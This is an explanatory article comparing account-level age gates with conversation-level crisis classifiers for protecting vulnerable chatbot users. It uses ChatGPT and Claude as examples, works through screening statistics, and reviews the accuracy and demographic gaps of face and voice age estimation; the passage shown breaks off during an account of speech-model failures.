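# User-level gating and conversation-level classifiers for protecting vulnerable users

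## How restricting accounts differs from monitoring conversations

Vulnerable users are people at higher risk of harm on an online service. They include children, adults with a lasting condition such as an eating disorder or a gambling problem, and people who were well last month but are suicidal tonight. Services have two main ways to protect them. A service can work out who the user is and restrict the account, or it can monitor what the user writes and act when a conversation shows signs of danger.

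Social networks and gambling sites have used both methods for years. AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, adopted them later. People still disagree about which method prevents more harm and how much it burdens everyone else, and the answer depends largely on who needs protection.

A *user-level gate* is a restriction on a person or account that lasts from one conversation to the next. The service bases it on identity, on age, on a status the user has declared, or on an inference about the user. A *conversation-level classifier* is a model that scores messages or whole conversations for signs of risk and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. Four features separate them:

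| Feature | User-level gate | Conversation-level classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the service judges | A person, through their account | A message or a conversation |
| Signal | A document, a face, a stated age or status, a pattern of past use | The words of the exchange |
| How long the judgement lasts | Months or years, until the user's status changes or an appeal succeeds | Minutes or hours |
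| Usual action | A restricted version of the service, or no access | A helpline message, a more careful reply, a human review |

The biggest practical difference is probably how long a decision lasts. A user-level gate that correctly identifies a child protects them in every later conversation, including those in which nothing they type looks alarming, but one that misclassifies an adult inconveniences them for just as long. A conversation-level classifier can respond to a crisis that nobody could have foreseen when the user signed up, and a mistake may result in only one unwanted banner, but it can't respond to a danger that doesn't show in the text of the conversation.

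Each method can fail in two ways. An age gate has a *missed-minor rate*, the share of minors it treats as adults, and a *restricted-adult rate*, the share of adults it treats as minors. A classifier has a *sensitivity*, the share of at-risk users or conversations that it flags, and a *false alarm rate*, the share of the rest that it flags. With a given model, a company can usually improve one figure in a pair only by worsening the other. For example, a stricter age gate catches more minors but also restricts more adults who behave like minors.

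### What a gate can establish

*Age assurance* means any method of establishing a user's age. It comes in three kinds. Verification relies on documents, such as a photographed passport. Estimation uses software to guess a person's age from their face or voice, usually from a selfie. Inference relies on behaviour and text, such as the times of day someone is active or the subjects they raise, and requires no action from the user. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, count parental control and consent as a further approach.

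Age verification is hard on adults who have no identity documents or do not want to show them. Age inference spares people that trouble, but the company has to keep studying its users. The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms, which Lueks and colleagues summarise, list five criteria for an age check: accuracy, reliability in everyday conditions, resistance to minors who try to get round it, intrusiveness, and fairness between groups. Where several methods do equally well, platforms should use the least intrusive. Britain's data protection code for children also allows services to treat every user as a child instead of working out users' ages.

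How a service uses the answer also matters. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) distinguishes services that give minors safer default settings from services that shut minors out. Services with safer defaults usually have a long relationship with the user, so they can adapt as they learn how the person behaves. Minors also have less reason to get around the age check if the defaults do not spoil the product for them. A service that shuts minors out may have to judge a new user's age without any history to go on. ChatGPT gives teenagers safer defaults, while Claude shuts them out.

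Restricting accounts works tolerably for age because age is an unusual vulnerability. It is a single fact that changes on a known date, and most people have a state document that records it. A suicidal crisis has no such document and may last a few hours. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, may appear in a medical record, but a chatbot company does not ordinarily hold that record, and an old diagnosis would not show whether the person is ill today. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is even harder to check for because it develops through use, so a check at sign-up would be too early to detect it.

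The exception is a user who declares the vulnerability. Gambling has a well-developed system for this called *self-exclusion*, in which gamblers ask to be barred from one operator, or from all licensed operators, for a set period. Chatbots have weaker versions, such as a ChatGPT setting that adults can turn on to reduce sensitive content. Any such arrangement depends on the person anticipating the problem and acting while well enough to do so. A company could also try to infer a mental illness from months of conversation and restrict the account. That would also be user-level gating, but it would require a much more sensitive guess than whether someone is 17.

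### ChatGPT: a teen version and a way out of it

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, and in August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with protections for minors on by default. As of early December 2026, the process starts with the age users give. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

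A model then estimates whether other accounts are likely to belong to someone under 18. OpenAI's January announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), lists four of the model's signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The system can class an account as a minor's even if the user has given an adult date of birth. The estimate can also change, so someone who has had the adult version for a year may later be moved to the teen version.

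OpenAI wrote in January that it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. This means it accepts wrongly restricting more adults in order to miss fewer minors. That tradeoff is easier to defend when adults mistaken for minors get a more limited chatbot than when they lose access entirely.

An account that moves into the teen version stays active, and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. ChatGPT then cuts back on gore, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, role-play that is sexual, romantic or violent, and material that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. The January list also covered depictions of self-harm. Under the rules for minors that accompanied the August launch, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT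 for Teens* also describes features such as reminders to take a break and tools that guide students through homework.

An adult whose account is restricted by mistake can have the restrictions lifted through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once an account has passed, OpenAI stops running age prediction on it. Where verification is available, an adult who dislikes the profiling can therefore end it, but only by giving a third party a selfie or ID.

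When OpenAI identifies a user as 18, the teen status ends, the teen protections switch off, and the parental link ends. OpenAI notifies the user and any parent with a linked account about a week beforehand, according to its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. It is still extending these automatic transitions to eligible accounts. If the system releases a teenager too early, only the teenager, not a parent, can go through verification to correct the mistake.

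A separate layer monitors conversations. When OpenAI's systems detect content that may relate to emotional distress, ChatGPT can show a small message, such as "Help is available", that directs users to local helplines without restricting what they can do. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, both what users type and the pages they view in Atlas, the company's web browser, can trigger the message.

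### Claude: adults only, with a helpline banner

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, to be 18 or over because it considers younger people at greater risk of bad effects from talking with chatbots. Users must affirm their age when they open an account. In December 2025, Anthropic said it used classifiers to help find users who had affirmed their age falsely. The classifiers flagged for review statements in conversation that a user was under 18, and the company disabled accounts it confirmed belonged to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user was a minor.

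The rule has since become broader, and owners now have a standard way to regain their accounts. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, dated May 2026, the company disables accounts on "indicators of minor activity", a looser test than an outright statement of age. The owner receives an email with a link to Yoti, another age-checking company, and can take a selfie for an age estimate, upload an ID, or share proof from Yoti's app that they are over 18. Passing the check restores the account, and Anthropic receives only the result.

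Phone users in some US states face an additional barrier because new laws require app stores to verify ages and pass them to developers. Claude is unavailable to users whom the store reports as under 18. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* warns that the company cannot correct a wrong age, so an adult wrongly reported as a minor has to contact Apple or Google, or perhaps the parent who set up the family account.

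Claude's crisis banner is part of a separate system, in which a small model scans active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. When the model detects these signs, the banner shows helplines for the user's region. It may also offer a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through dangerous moments, which users can write in about five minutes on the website of the nonprofit Koko. Users can dismiss the banner, and whether they use the resources doesn't affect their accounts. Once shown, the banner doesn't reappear for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*.

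The detector is deliberately broad. Under Anthropic's written protocol on suicide and self-harm, it responds to a user's own distress, to someone asking how to help another person, and to fiction centred on these themes. A worried brother and a crime novelist can therefore both get the banner, which doesn't mean that either has been classified as suicidal. The company would rather offer unneeded help than miss a person who could use it. That preference seems sensible when one click removes the banner, but it would be much harder to justify if each flag locked an account.

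### Where the two methods mix

ChatGPT and Claude both combine the two methods. The topics of a person's conversations help to determine whether ChatGPT treats the account as a teenager's, and a Claude user who mentions being in tenth grade could lose the account. These are still user-level gates, because the judgement is about the person and the restriction outlasts the conversations that prompted it, but they raise the same privacy question as any other system that reads what people write.

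Conversation monitoring can also lead to account restrictions for reasons unrelated to age. Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn suspected violators or limit or terminate their access.

ChatGPT's parental alerts need both methods. First, a parent or teenager proposes linking their accounts, and the other must accept. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that automated systems then look for prompts that suggest a serious self-harm concern, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what the systems find. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the parent gets an email, text or push notification that describes the type of concern but includes nothing from the conversation. OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating with the August launch. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but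 the parent will be notified. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* cautions that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss things.

An alert therefore depends on every step in the process working. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026) discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts about these conversations.

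Adults have had a similar feature since May 2026, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents as an extension of the parental alerts. With Trusted Contact, a user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and if they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message. The contact only receives this notification, whereas a linked parent can also manage some of a teenager's settings. Trusted Contact is the closest either product comes to letting users declare that they are vulnerable, since they in effect tell the company in advance whom to reach in a crisis.

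### Two distressed users

Suppose a 16-year-old writes to ChatGPT about not wanting to be alive. If they gave their real age, they are already in the teen version, and its limits on role-play and emotional dependence have applied to every conversation so far. If they claimed to be 19, they have the adult version until age prediction moves them, which may take a while on a new account with little history. The helpline message can appear in both cases because it depends on what they write. A parent will hear about the conversation only if the parent's and teenager's accounts were already linked and both the systems and the reviewers treat the conversation as serious.

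On Claude, the same teenager gets no account if they are honest at sign-up, and therefore no banner. They may turn instead to a chatbot with fewer protections, an effect known as *displacement*. If they lie, they get the same service as an adult, which may be quite good. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, Claude surfaced crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back. But a teenager who mentions being 16 during a crisis gives Anthropic grounds, in the same message, to show a helpline banner and to close the account. Anthropic has a real reason to keep minors out, but the rule gives teenagers who already have accounts a motive to hide their age, the fact that would most help Claude answer well.

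For a 40-year-old in the same state, the age gates offer no protection. They can only mistake the user for a minor, which could put them in ChatGPT's teen version or suspend their Claude account until they produce a selfie or an ID. Help has to come from the conversation. ChatGPT can show its helpline message, and if the user set up Trusted Contact beforehand, a friend may get a text within about an hour. Claude shows its banner and tells nobody else. If the user dismisses the banner and keeps writing for another ninety minutes, it will not reappear in that time, and their protection then depends on Claude's replies.

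## What base rates and error costs imply for each design

An age gate and a crisis classifier are both screening tests. Like a mammogram programme, each applies an imperfect check to a large group to find a smaller one, and most of the people it checks need no protection. Most of what medical statisticians have learned about such tests also applies to chatbots. A test's usefulness depends on its accuracy, the *base rate* (how common the condition is among everyone checked) and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

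### How often a flag is correct

*Predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are truly what the flag says. It is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) derives this from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The last term becomes a problem when a condition is rare, because nearly everyone is then free of it and even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

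A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age gate misses 10% of minors, close to the 12% that Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported for ChatGPT's age prediction. It also restricts 5% of adults. The gate therefore leaves 10,000 minors unprotected and restricts 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone it restricts.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose the same share applies here, which is 1,500 people. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of them. If it also flags 1% of everyone else, that adds 9,985 people who are not at risk.

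| Illustrative test | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gate | 90,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| Crisis classifier, 1% false alarm rate | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| Crisis classifier, 0.1% false alarm rate | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 150 | about 57% |

The third row describes a better model, because a company that merely raised the threshold on the old one would lose some sensitivity.

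The gate has the best predictive value in the table despite being the least accurate test, mainly because minors are much more common than suicidal users. A test's *likelihood ratio*, its sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds. The ratio is 18 for the gate and 90 for the weaker classifier. The odds that a random user is a minor start at 1 to 9, so a flag from the gate raises them to 2 to 1. The odds that a random user is suicidal start at about 1 to 666, so a flag from the weaker classifier raises them only to about 1 to 7.

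Suicide research provides a real example of the same effect. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10. At those ratios, between 0.06% and 0.10% of the people flagged in the general population would die by suicide within a year. Among flagged patients leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, the figure would be 11% to 17%.

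Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that at a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right, and they doubt that prediction tools can reach it. At a base rate of 0.15%, the ratio would have to be about 666. A chatbot classifier has an easier task because it looks for distress that someone has already put into words rather than forecasting a death. A ratio of several hundred may therefore be possible, but a company that reports only "90% accuracy" has given no evidence that its classifier achieves one.

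Low base rates also make misses hard to count. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which tested detectors for risky chatbot behaviour, had people check only the replies that the detectors flagged. It could therefore estimate what share of flags were correct (predictive value) but not what share of risky replies the detectors caught (sensitivity). Estimating misses requires reviewing conversations at random, as clinicians did with 600 conversations in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of mental health AI. If reviewers find no missed case among *n* conversations, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.5% for 600. If only 0.15% of conversations involved risk, a classifier that caught nothing could still produce that result. At that rate, reviewers would need to read about 67,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 at-risk ones.

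### The at-risk users whom an age gate leaves out

If suicidal risk is equally common at all ages, 1,350 of the 1,500 at-risk users in the example are adults. A perfect age gate would cover the other 150, who are minors. The imperfect one covers 135 of them, or 9% of all at-risk users, plus a few adults it restricts by mistake.

Risk may well be higher among teenagers, but the conclusion is fairly robust. If minors were three times as likely as adults to be at risk, adults would still make up three quarters of the at-risk group. Minors would have to be nine times as likely to make up half of it. The conclusion does depend on the service's audience. On a companion app where half the users are minors, the gate would cover half of the at-risk users if minors and adults were equally likely to be at risk.

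### When a flag is worth acting on

A predictive value of 12% sounds poor, but whether it is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let *p* be the probability that a user is at risk, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, because the action is a mistake only if the user is not at risk. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

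*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for machine learning. The costs need not be money, and only their ratio matters. The service should act on a 1% probability of risk if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but only when risk is more likely than not if the two are equally bad.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer people's values from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a company that shows helplines to crime novelists is treating an unwanted banner as a very small harm compared with missing someone at risk.

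C_miss is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that the action would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm the user suffers. If a helpline banner never changed what anyone did, C_miss would be zero however bad the outcome, and no probability would justify showing the banner. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on evidence that the action helps.

In the example, the classifier with a 1% false alarm rate sends about seven unneeded banners for each one that reaches somebody at risk. That is acceptable if the banner does any real good, but it wouldn't be if each flag sent police to the user's door. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) make this argument for medicine in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, saying that there is often no universally best threshold. They cite an economic study of American primary care in which a safety plan with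 follow-up phone calls was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would go on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the minimum was 1.7%. Those figures concern future attempts, so they don't transfer directly to a classifier that detects present distress, but they show how low a useful predictive value can be. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also warn of "alarm fatigue", in which staff who see too many false alarms stop paying attention. The same could happen to human reviewers at a chatbot company, and to users who learn to dismiss the banner unread.

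The rule applies to each person separately, so a group's average can mislead. A group with a predictive value of 12% might include some people whose own probability is 60% and many whose probability is 2%. A service could show everyone in the group a banner and send only the people at 60% to a human reviewer.

For the age gate, the rule helps explain why OpenAI gives people the teen version when it is unsure of their age. In the example, a new user the company knows nothing about has a 10% chance of being a minor. Restricting that user is the right decision if missing a minor is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult. Closing the account instead would raise C_false and therefore the threshold.

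Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the base rate has the same effect on decisions as doubling the cost of a miss. A chatbot for psychiatric patients should therefore intervene on weaker signs than a coding assistant, even if both operators value each life equally.

The rule makes both gates and classifiers unnecessary when a protection places no burden on people who don't need it. Elkan notes that if acting is no worse than not acting, even when there is nothing to detect, the best policy is to act in every case. Break reminders may come close to meeting this condition on some services. So may training a model to respond well to distressed people, which protects users of any age whether or not the company has worked out who they are.

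### How errors build up over time

The figures so far count each person once, which understates the effect of the gate's errors because each error persists across conversations. If each of the 45,000 restricted adults has five conversations a week, the gate wrongly limits 225,000 conversations every week until those adults verify their age. A missed minor can go undetected for even longer, since a teenager who enjoys the adult version has no reason to report the error.

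OpenAI reruns its age predictions, which can correct earlier errors in ChatGPT's gate but also introduce new ones. If a gate reclassified every adult each month with a 5% error rate, and the errors were independent, it would place 46% of adults in the teen version at least once a year. The real share would probably be far smaller, because someone whose habits look adult in March will usually look adult in April. Adults can remove the risk by verifying their age, but OpenAI does not offer verification to every account.

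A classifier makes a new judgement on each message, so small error rates add up. With a false alarm rate *f* per message, the chance of at least one false alarm over *n* independent messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At 0.1% per message, that is about 18% over 200 messages. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, applied the same formula to recommended American screening for cancers and sexually transmitted diseases. They estimated that 85.5% of women and 38.9% of men in their baseline group would get at least one false positive in a lifetime, though most of the individual tests were wrong no more than about 5% of the time.

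A classifier's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. The 1% in the worked example is per user per week. To stay at that rate for someone who sends 50 messages a week, the classifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per message.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, as White and Algeri state explicitly. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a chatbot, because the features of a message that cause classifier errors, such as dark humour or a fictional murder plot, tend to recur in the same person's writing. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes how to check the assumption by repeatedly testing people whose true condition is known and comparing the results with what independence predicts.

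*TAF-MED* (2026) allows a rough version of this check, although it measured failures in chatbots' replies, not in classifiers. The researchers ran 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user declared an intention to self-treat. The replies were unsafe 26.4% of the time at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If those failures had been independent, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 71.6%, because failures tended to occur in the same conversations. The second reply was unsafe in 53.7% of conversations that began with a safe reply and in 88% of those that began with an unsafe one.

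Signs of risk also seem to cluster in certain users. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users. If such signs were scattered at random, those figures would imply that the average user sent about seven messages a week. The true average is very likely higher, which would mean that the concerning messages come from fewer people than chance would predict, each sending several.

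Clustering changes which users receive false alarms but not the total number. At a rate of 0.1% per message, a thousand users who each send 200 messages will receive about 200 false alarms in total. If the errors are independent, about 180 people will receive at least one. If they are heavily clustered, 20 people might receive ten each. For the novelist among those 20, the classifier's errors are nearly as persistent as a gate's, though each one still triggers only a banner.

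A classifier that misses half of all worrying messages would still flag 97% of the people who send five of them, if its errors were independent. But they may not be, since it may miss all five messages from someone who writes indirectly or in a language it handles badly.

### Requiring both signals or acting on either

A service that has both a gate and a classifier must decide how to combine them. Suppose it wants to reach the 150 at-risk minors in the example, using the classifier with a 1% false alarm rate. Assume that the gate and the classifier each detect 90% of this group and that their errors are independent.

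| Rule | At-risk minors reached | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 135 (90%) | 135,000 |
| Classifier only | 135 (90%) | about 11,300 |
| Both must agree | about 122 (81%) | about 1,500 |
| Either is enough | about 149 (99%) | about 145,000 |

Requiring both signals misses 13 or 14 more at-risk minors than the classifier alone, but flags nearly 10,000 fewer other people. This design suits intrusive actions such as telling a parent. ChatGPT's parental alerts work this way, but only for linked accounts, so their reach is lower than 81%. If a third of teenagers had linked accounts, the alerts could reach at most a third of those at risk. Acting on either signal suits mild protections, particularly when each signal triggers its own response, with the gate setting the defaults and the classifier adding a banner.

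Independence matters here too, and it probably fails to some extent, since a teenager who writes like a guarded adult may get past both tests. If the two tests missed exactly the same minors, either rule would reach 90% of minors. If they never missed the same one, requiring both tests to flag a user would reach 80%, and accepting a flag from either would reach all of them. The 99% figure is therefore the less reliable of the two, because a second test adds nothing when it misses the same minors as the first.

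The same reasoning applies to checking a single flag a second time. In the example, a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the classifier's predictive value from 12% to about 92%, but would cut its sensitivity to 81%. Running the same model again on the same text would add almost nothing. Balayla recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test, and human review of flagged conversations is one way to do that. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* used a cheaper version, in which a small model screened the replies and a large language model judged those that remained. Human reviewers agreed with 96.6% of the resulting flags, compared with 88.4% of those from the large model alone.

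A service could also wait for repeated signs. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses rules that count a person as positive only after at least *k* positive tests out of *n*. Requiring two flagged messages out of 200 would cut the share of users with a false alarm from 18% to under 2%, if errors were independent. But clustering of errors would undo much of that reduction, and a person who disclosed a plan only once would get no help.

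### Where each design has the advantage

The best argument for a gate is that without one, everybody gets the same rules. The chatbot in the example would have to give either 100,000 minors the adult version or 900,000 adults the teen version. With a gate, 55,000 people get the wrong version. OpenAI makes this argument when it writes that age prediction allows it to "treat adults like adults". A gate also helps against harms that no single message reveals. A teenager who chats cheerfully with a companion character for four hours every night may never type a sentence that a crisis classifier should flag, but the teen version's defaults still apply, and so do any quiet hours, when a parent has blocked use.

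However, the error rates leave out the burden of the check itself. To find 100,000 minors, the service must also assess 900,000 adults, including the 855,000 it judges correctly. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, Greene (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects on these grounds to Meta's agreement with 52 attorneys general. The settlement limits how often Meta's age checks may err, but every user, adult or minor, must undergo age estimation, which Greene regards as a threat to users' rights in itself. Someone who agrees would add a term for the burden on each person checked, alongside C_false and C_miss. With a million users, even a small burden per person could determine which design is better.

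A classifier's main advantage is that it can reach adults, who make up nine tenths of the at-risk users in the example. It doesn't need anyone's name, face or date of birth, but it still reduces privacy because it must process what everyone writes.

The hardest cases for both designs are slow harms to adults, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. An age gate does not cover them, and one conversation may contain too little evidence for a classifier. A company could combine weak signals over several weeks, which would make detection more accurate if the signals were reasonably independent. But if it used the result to restrict accounts, it would be gating on a condition far less common among users than being a minor.

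## How accurately services can tell minors from adults

The age gate in the worked example missed 10% of minors and restricted 5% of adults. Some real systems do better and others do far worse, depending on the method, the software and how close the user is to 18. Researchers have tested age estimation from faces more thoroughly than any other method, partly because governments have millions of photographs of people whose birth dates they know.

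### Estimating age from a face

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the largest tests of age-estimation software, which companies submit. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

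The standard measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. On a set of visa photos that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 in a decade. For 18- to 24-year-olds in the immigration-office photos, the 2025 errors range from 2.2 years for Regula's algorithm to 5.9 for the least accurate one. The newest algorithm submitted by Yoti, which checks ages for Claude, had an error of 3.3 years, but NIST tests prototypes and the version Yoti sells may differ.

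Mean error is a poor guide to how well a gate works, because only large overestimates let minors through. Neurotechnology's algorithm had a mean error of 3.2 years on young adults, slightly smaller than Yoti's on the same group. But it estimated 16.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, compared with 6.7% for Yoti's.

### Why services ask for a face that looks 25

A service that accepted everyone whose face looked 18 or older would let through many 17-year-olds who look slightly older than they are. Services therefore often add a buffer, commonly by accepting people who look at least 25 and asking everyone else for further proof, such as an ID. Adults who look younger than 25 are restricted until they provide it.

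The table shows how three of NIST's algorithms perform on the immigration-office photos at two thresholds. The adult columns give every age from 18 to 71 equal weight.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds missed, threshold 25 | 17-year-olds missed, threshold 28 | Adults restricted, threshold 25 | Adults restricted, threshold 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
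| Viante (000) | 37.3% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% |

Moving the threshold from 25 to 28 removes more than 60% of the misses in each row but restricts another 5 to 7 adults in every 100. Viante's algorithm restricts the fewest adults mainly because it overestimates young people's ages, which also leads it to let minors through. To miss no more than 1% of 17-year-olds, a service would need a threshold between 26 and 36, depending on the algorithm. To miss no more than 10%, it would need a threshold of at least 22.

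Most of the burden on adults comes from the buffer. If every age from 18 to 71 is equally common, 18- to 24-year-olds make up 13% of adults, so even a flawless algorithm would restrict 13% of adults at a threshold of 25. Idemia's restricts 14%. Nearly all of them are among the youngest adults. At the same threshold, Yoti's algorithm turns away about 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds, and Idemia's turns away 97% and 90%. Most users of that age therefore have to prove their age with ID instead of a selfie. A chatbot popular with students would restrict a much larger share of its adults than the table shows.

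*Part F* of Australia's government-backed Age Assurance Technology Trial covers how multi-step checks can reduce error rates. When only people who fail the first check go on to a second, the second can correct errors about adults but not errors about minors. An adult who looks 22 and fails the first check can show a passport and get in, but a 17-year-old who looks 26 passes the first check and never reaches the second. Adding a second check therefore makes a high threshold easier to justify, because adults who are wrongly stopped have another way to get in.

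An ID check has no estimation error because the document gives a date of birth, but the document may be fake or may not belong to the person using the account. German law addresses the second problem for pornography. Lueks and colleagues explain that approved systems there must combine reliable identification with secure authentication each time someone enters. A single age check, done when someone opens an account or appeals against a restriction, does not show who is using the account six months later.

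Face estimation is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest missed-minor rate at a threshold of 25, at 1.7% plus or minus 1 percentage point. The best algorithm may differ by task, however. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that in an earlier round, Yoti had the lowest mean error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest missed-minor rate at a threshold of 25. A country with an age limit of 16 and a chatbot with an age limit of 18 might reasonably choose different suppliers.

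### Differences by sex, birthplace and skin tone

Face estimation misses girls more often than boys. In NIST's 2025 results for 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms missed a higher share of girls than boys at a threshold of 25. Yoti's newest entry missed 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls.

Accuracy also varies by birthplace. Hanaoka and colleagues compared people born in six regions of Africa, Asia and Europe. For 25 of the 33 algorithms, 17-year-old girls born in West Africa were the group most likely to pass as 25. One of the most accurate algorithms, from Innovatrics, wrongly passed 22% of them, compared with 1.4% of East Asian girls and none of the 17-year-old boys from Eastern Europe. An algorithm with a low average error rate can therefore still give some groups little protection. Biometric Update reports that such gaps have narrowed among the newest algorithms.

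NIST does not report results by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that lighting and camera settings make skin tone hard to measure from a photograph, and that software may also respond to features such as cheekbones and eyebrows. They use region of birth as an imperfect substitute for ethnicity.

The Australian trial is the better-known source on skin tone, but accounts of its findings conflict. When it announced the results, the Albanese Government said the trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* concludes that age estimation "can be done in Australia" and that independent evaluation generally supported the companies' performance claims. It also acknowledges that Indigenous people are underrepresented. The overall conclusion is little guide to error rates, since a company could deploy any of the algorithms in the table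 above, including the one that misses 37% of 17-year-olds.

The trial's report observed "increased false positives for users with darker skin tones or aged 16-20", according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. But the final report says there was no significant evidence of a systematic disparity across skin tone groups. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian then analysed the trial's data and found lower accuracy for people with Indigenous or South-East Asian backgrounds. Young people from these backgrounds were more likely to pass as old enough, and older people were more likely to be taken for minors.

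The second and third findings could both be correct. South-East Asian people have a wide range of skin tones, so averaging results by skin tone could hide an error that affects them as a group. This is a reason to ask for rates of both kinds of error by sex and ethnic background as well as by skin tone.

### Estimating age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to AI products rather than type, so a service may want to judge age from speech. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose audio models could do this. It used recordings of 278 American children aged roughly 5 to 11, and asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18 and how old they were.

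The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the lowest rate, on 30-second clips, and the highest, on six-second excerpts from the same clips. Only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and recording condition stayed under the researchers' 5% limit. In one condition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's age estimates were off by an average of 1.5 years, compared with 1.1 years if it had answered "seven" for every child.

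These are missed-minor rates for an age limit of 13. The study included no adults, so it has no restricted-adult rate, and a model that answered "no" to every threshold question would have scored perfectly. The researchers didn't test software built to estimate age from speech, and newer general models may do better. The three failures they ran into will probably stay relevant longer than the rates, because none of them produced a warning.

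The first was corrupted input. Google software that packages audio for Gemini encoded each recording twice, so the model received an unreadable string. The model still returned confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips and described small children as having resonant adult voices. The average estimate was 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. When the researchers updated the software, the estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

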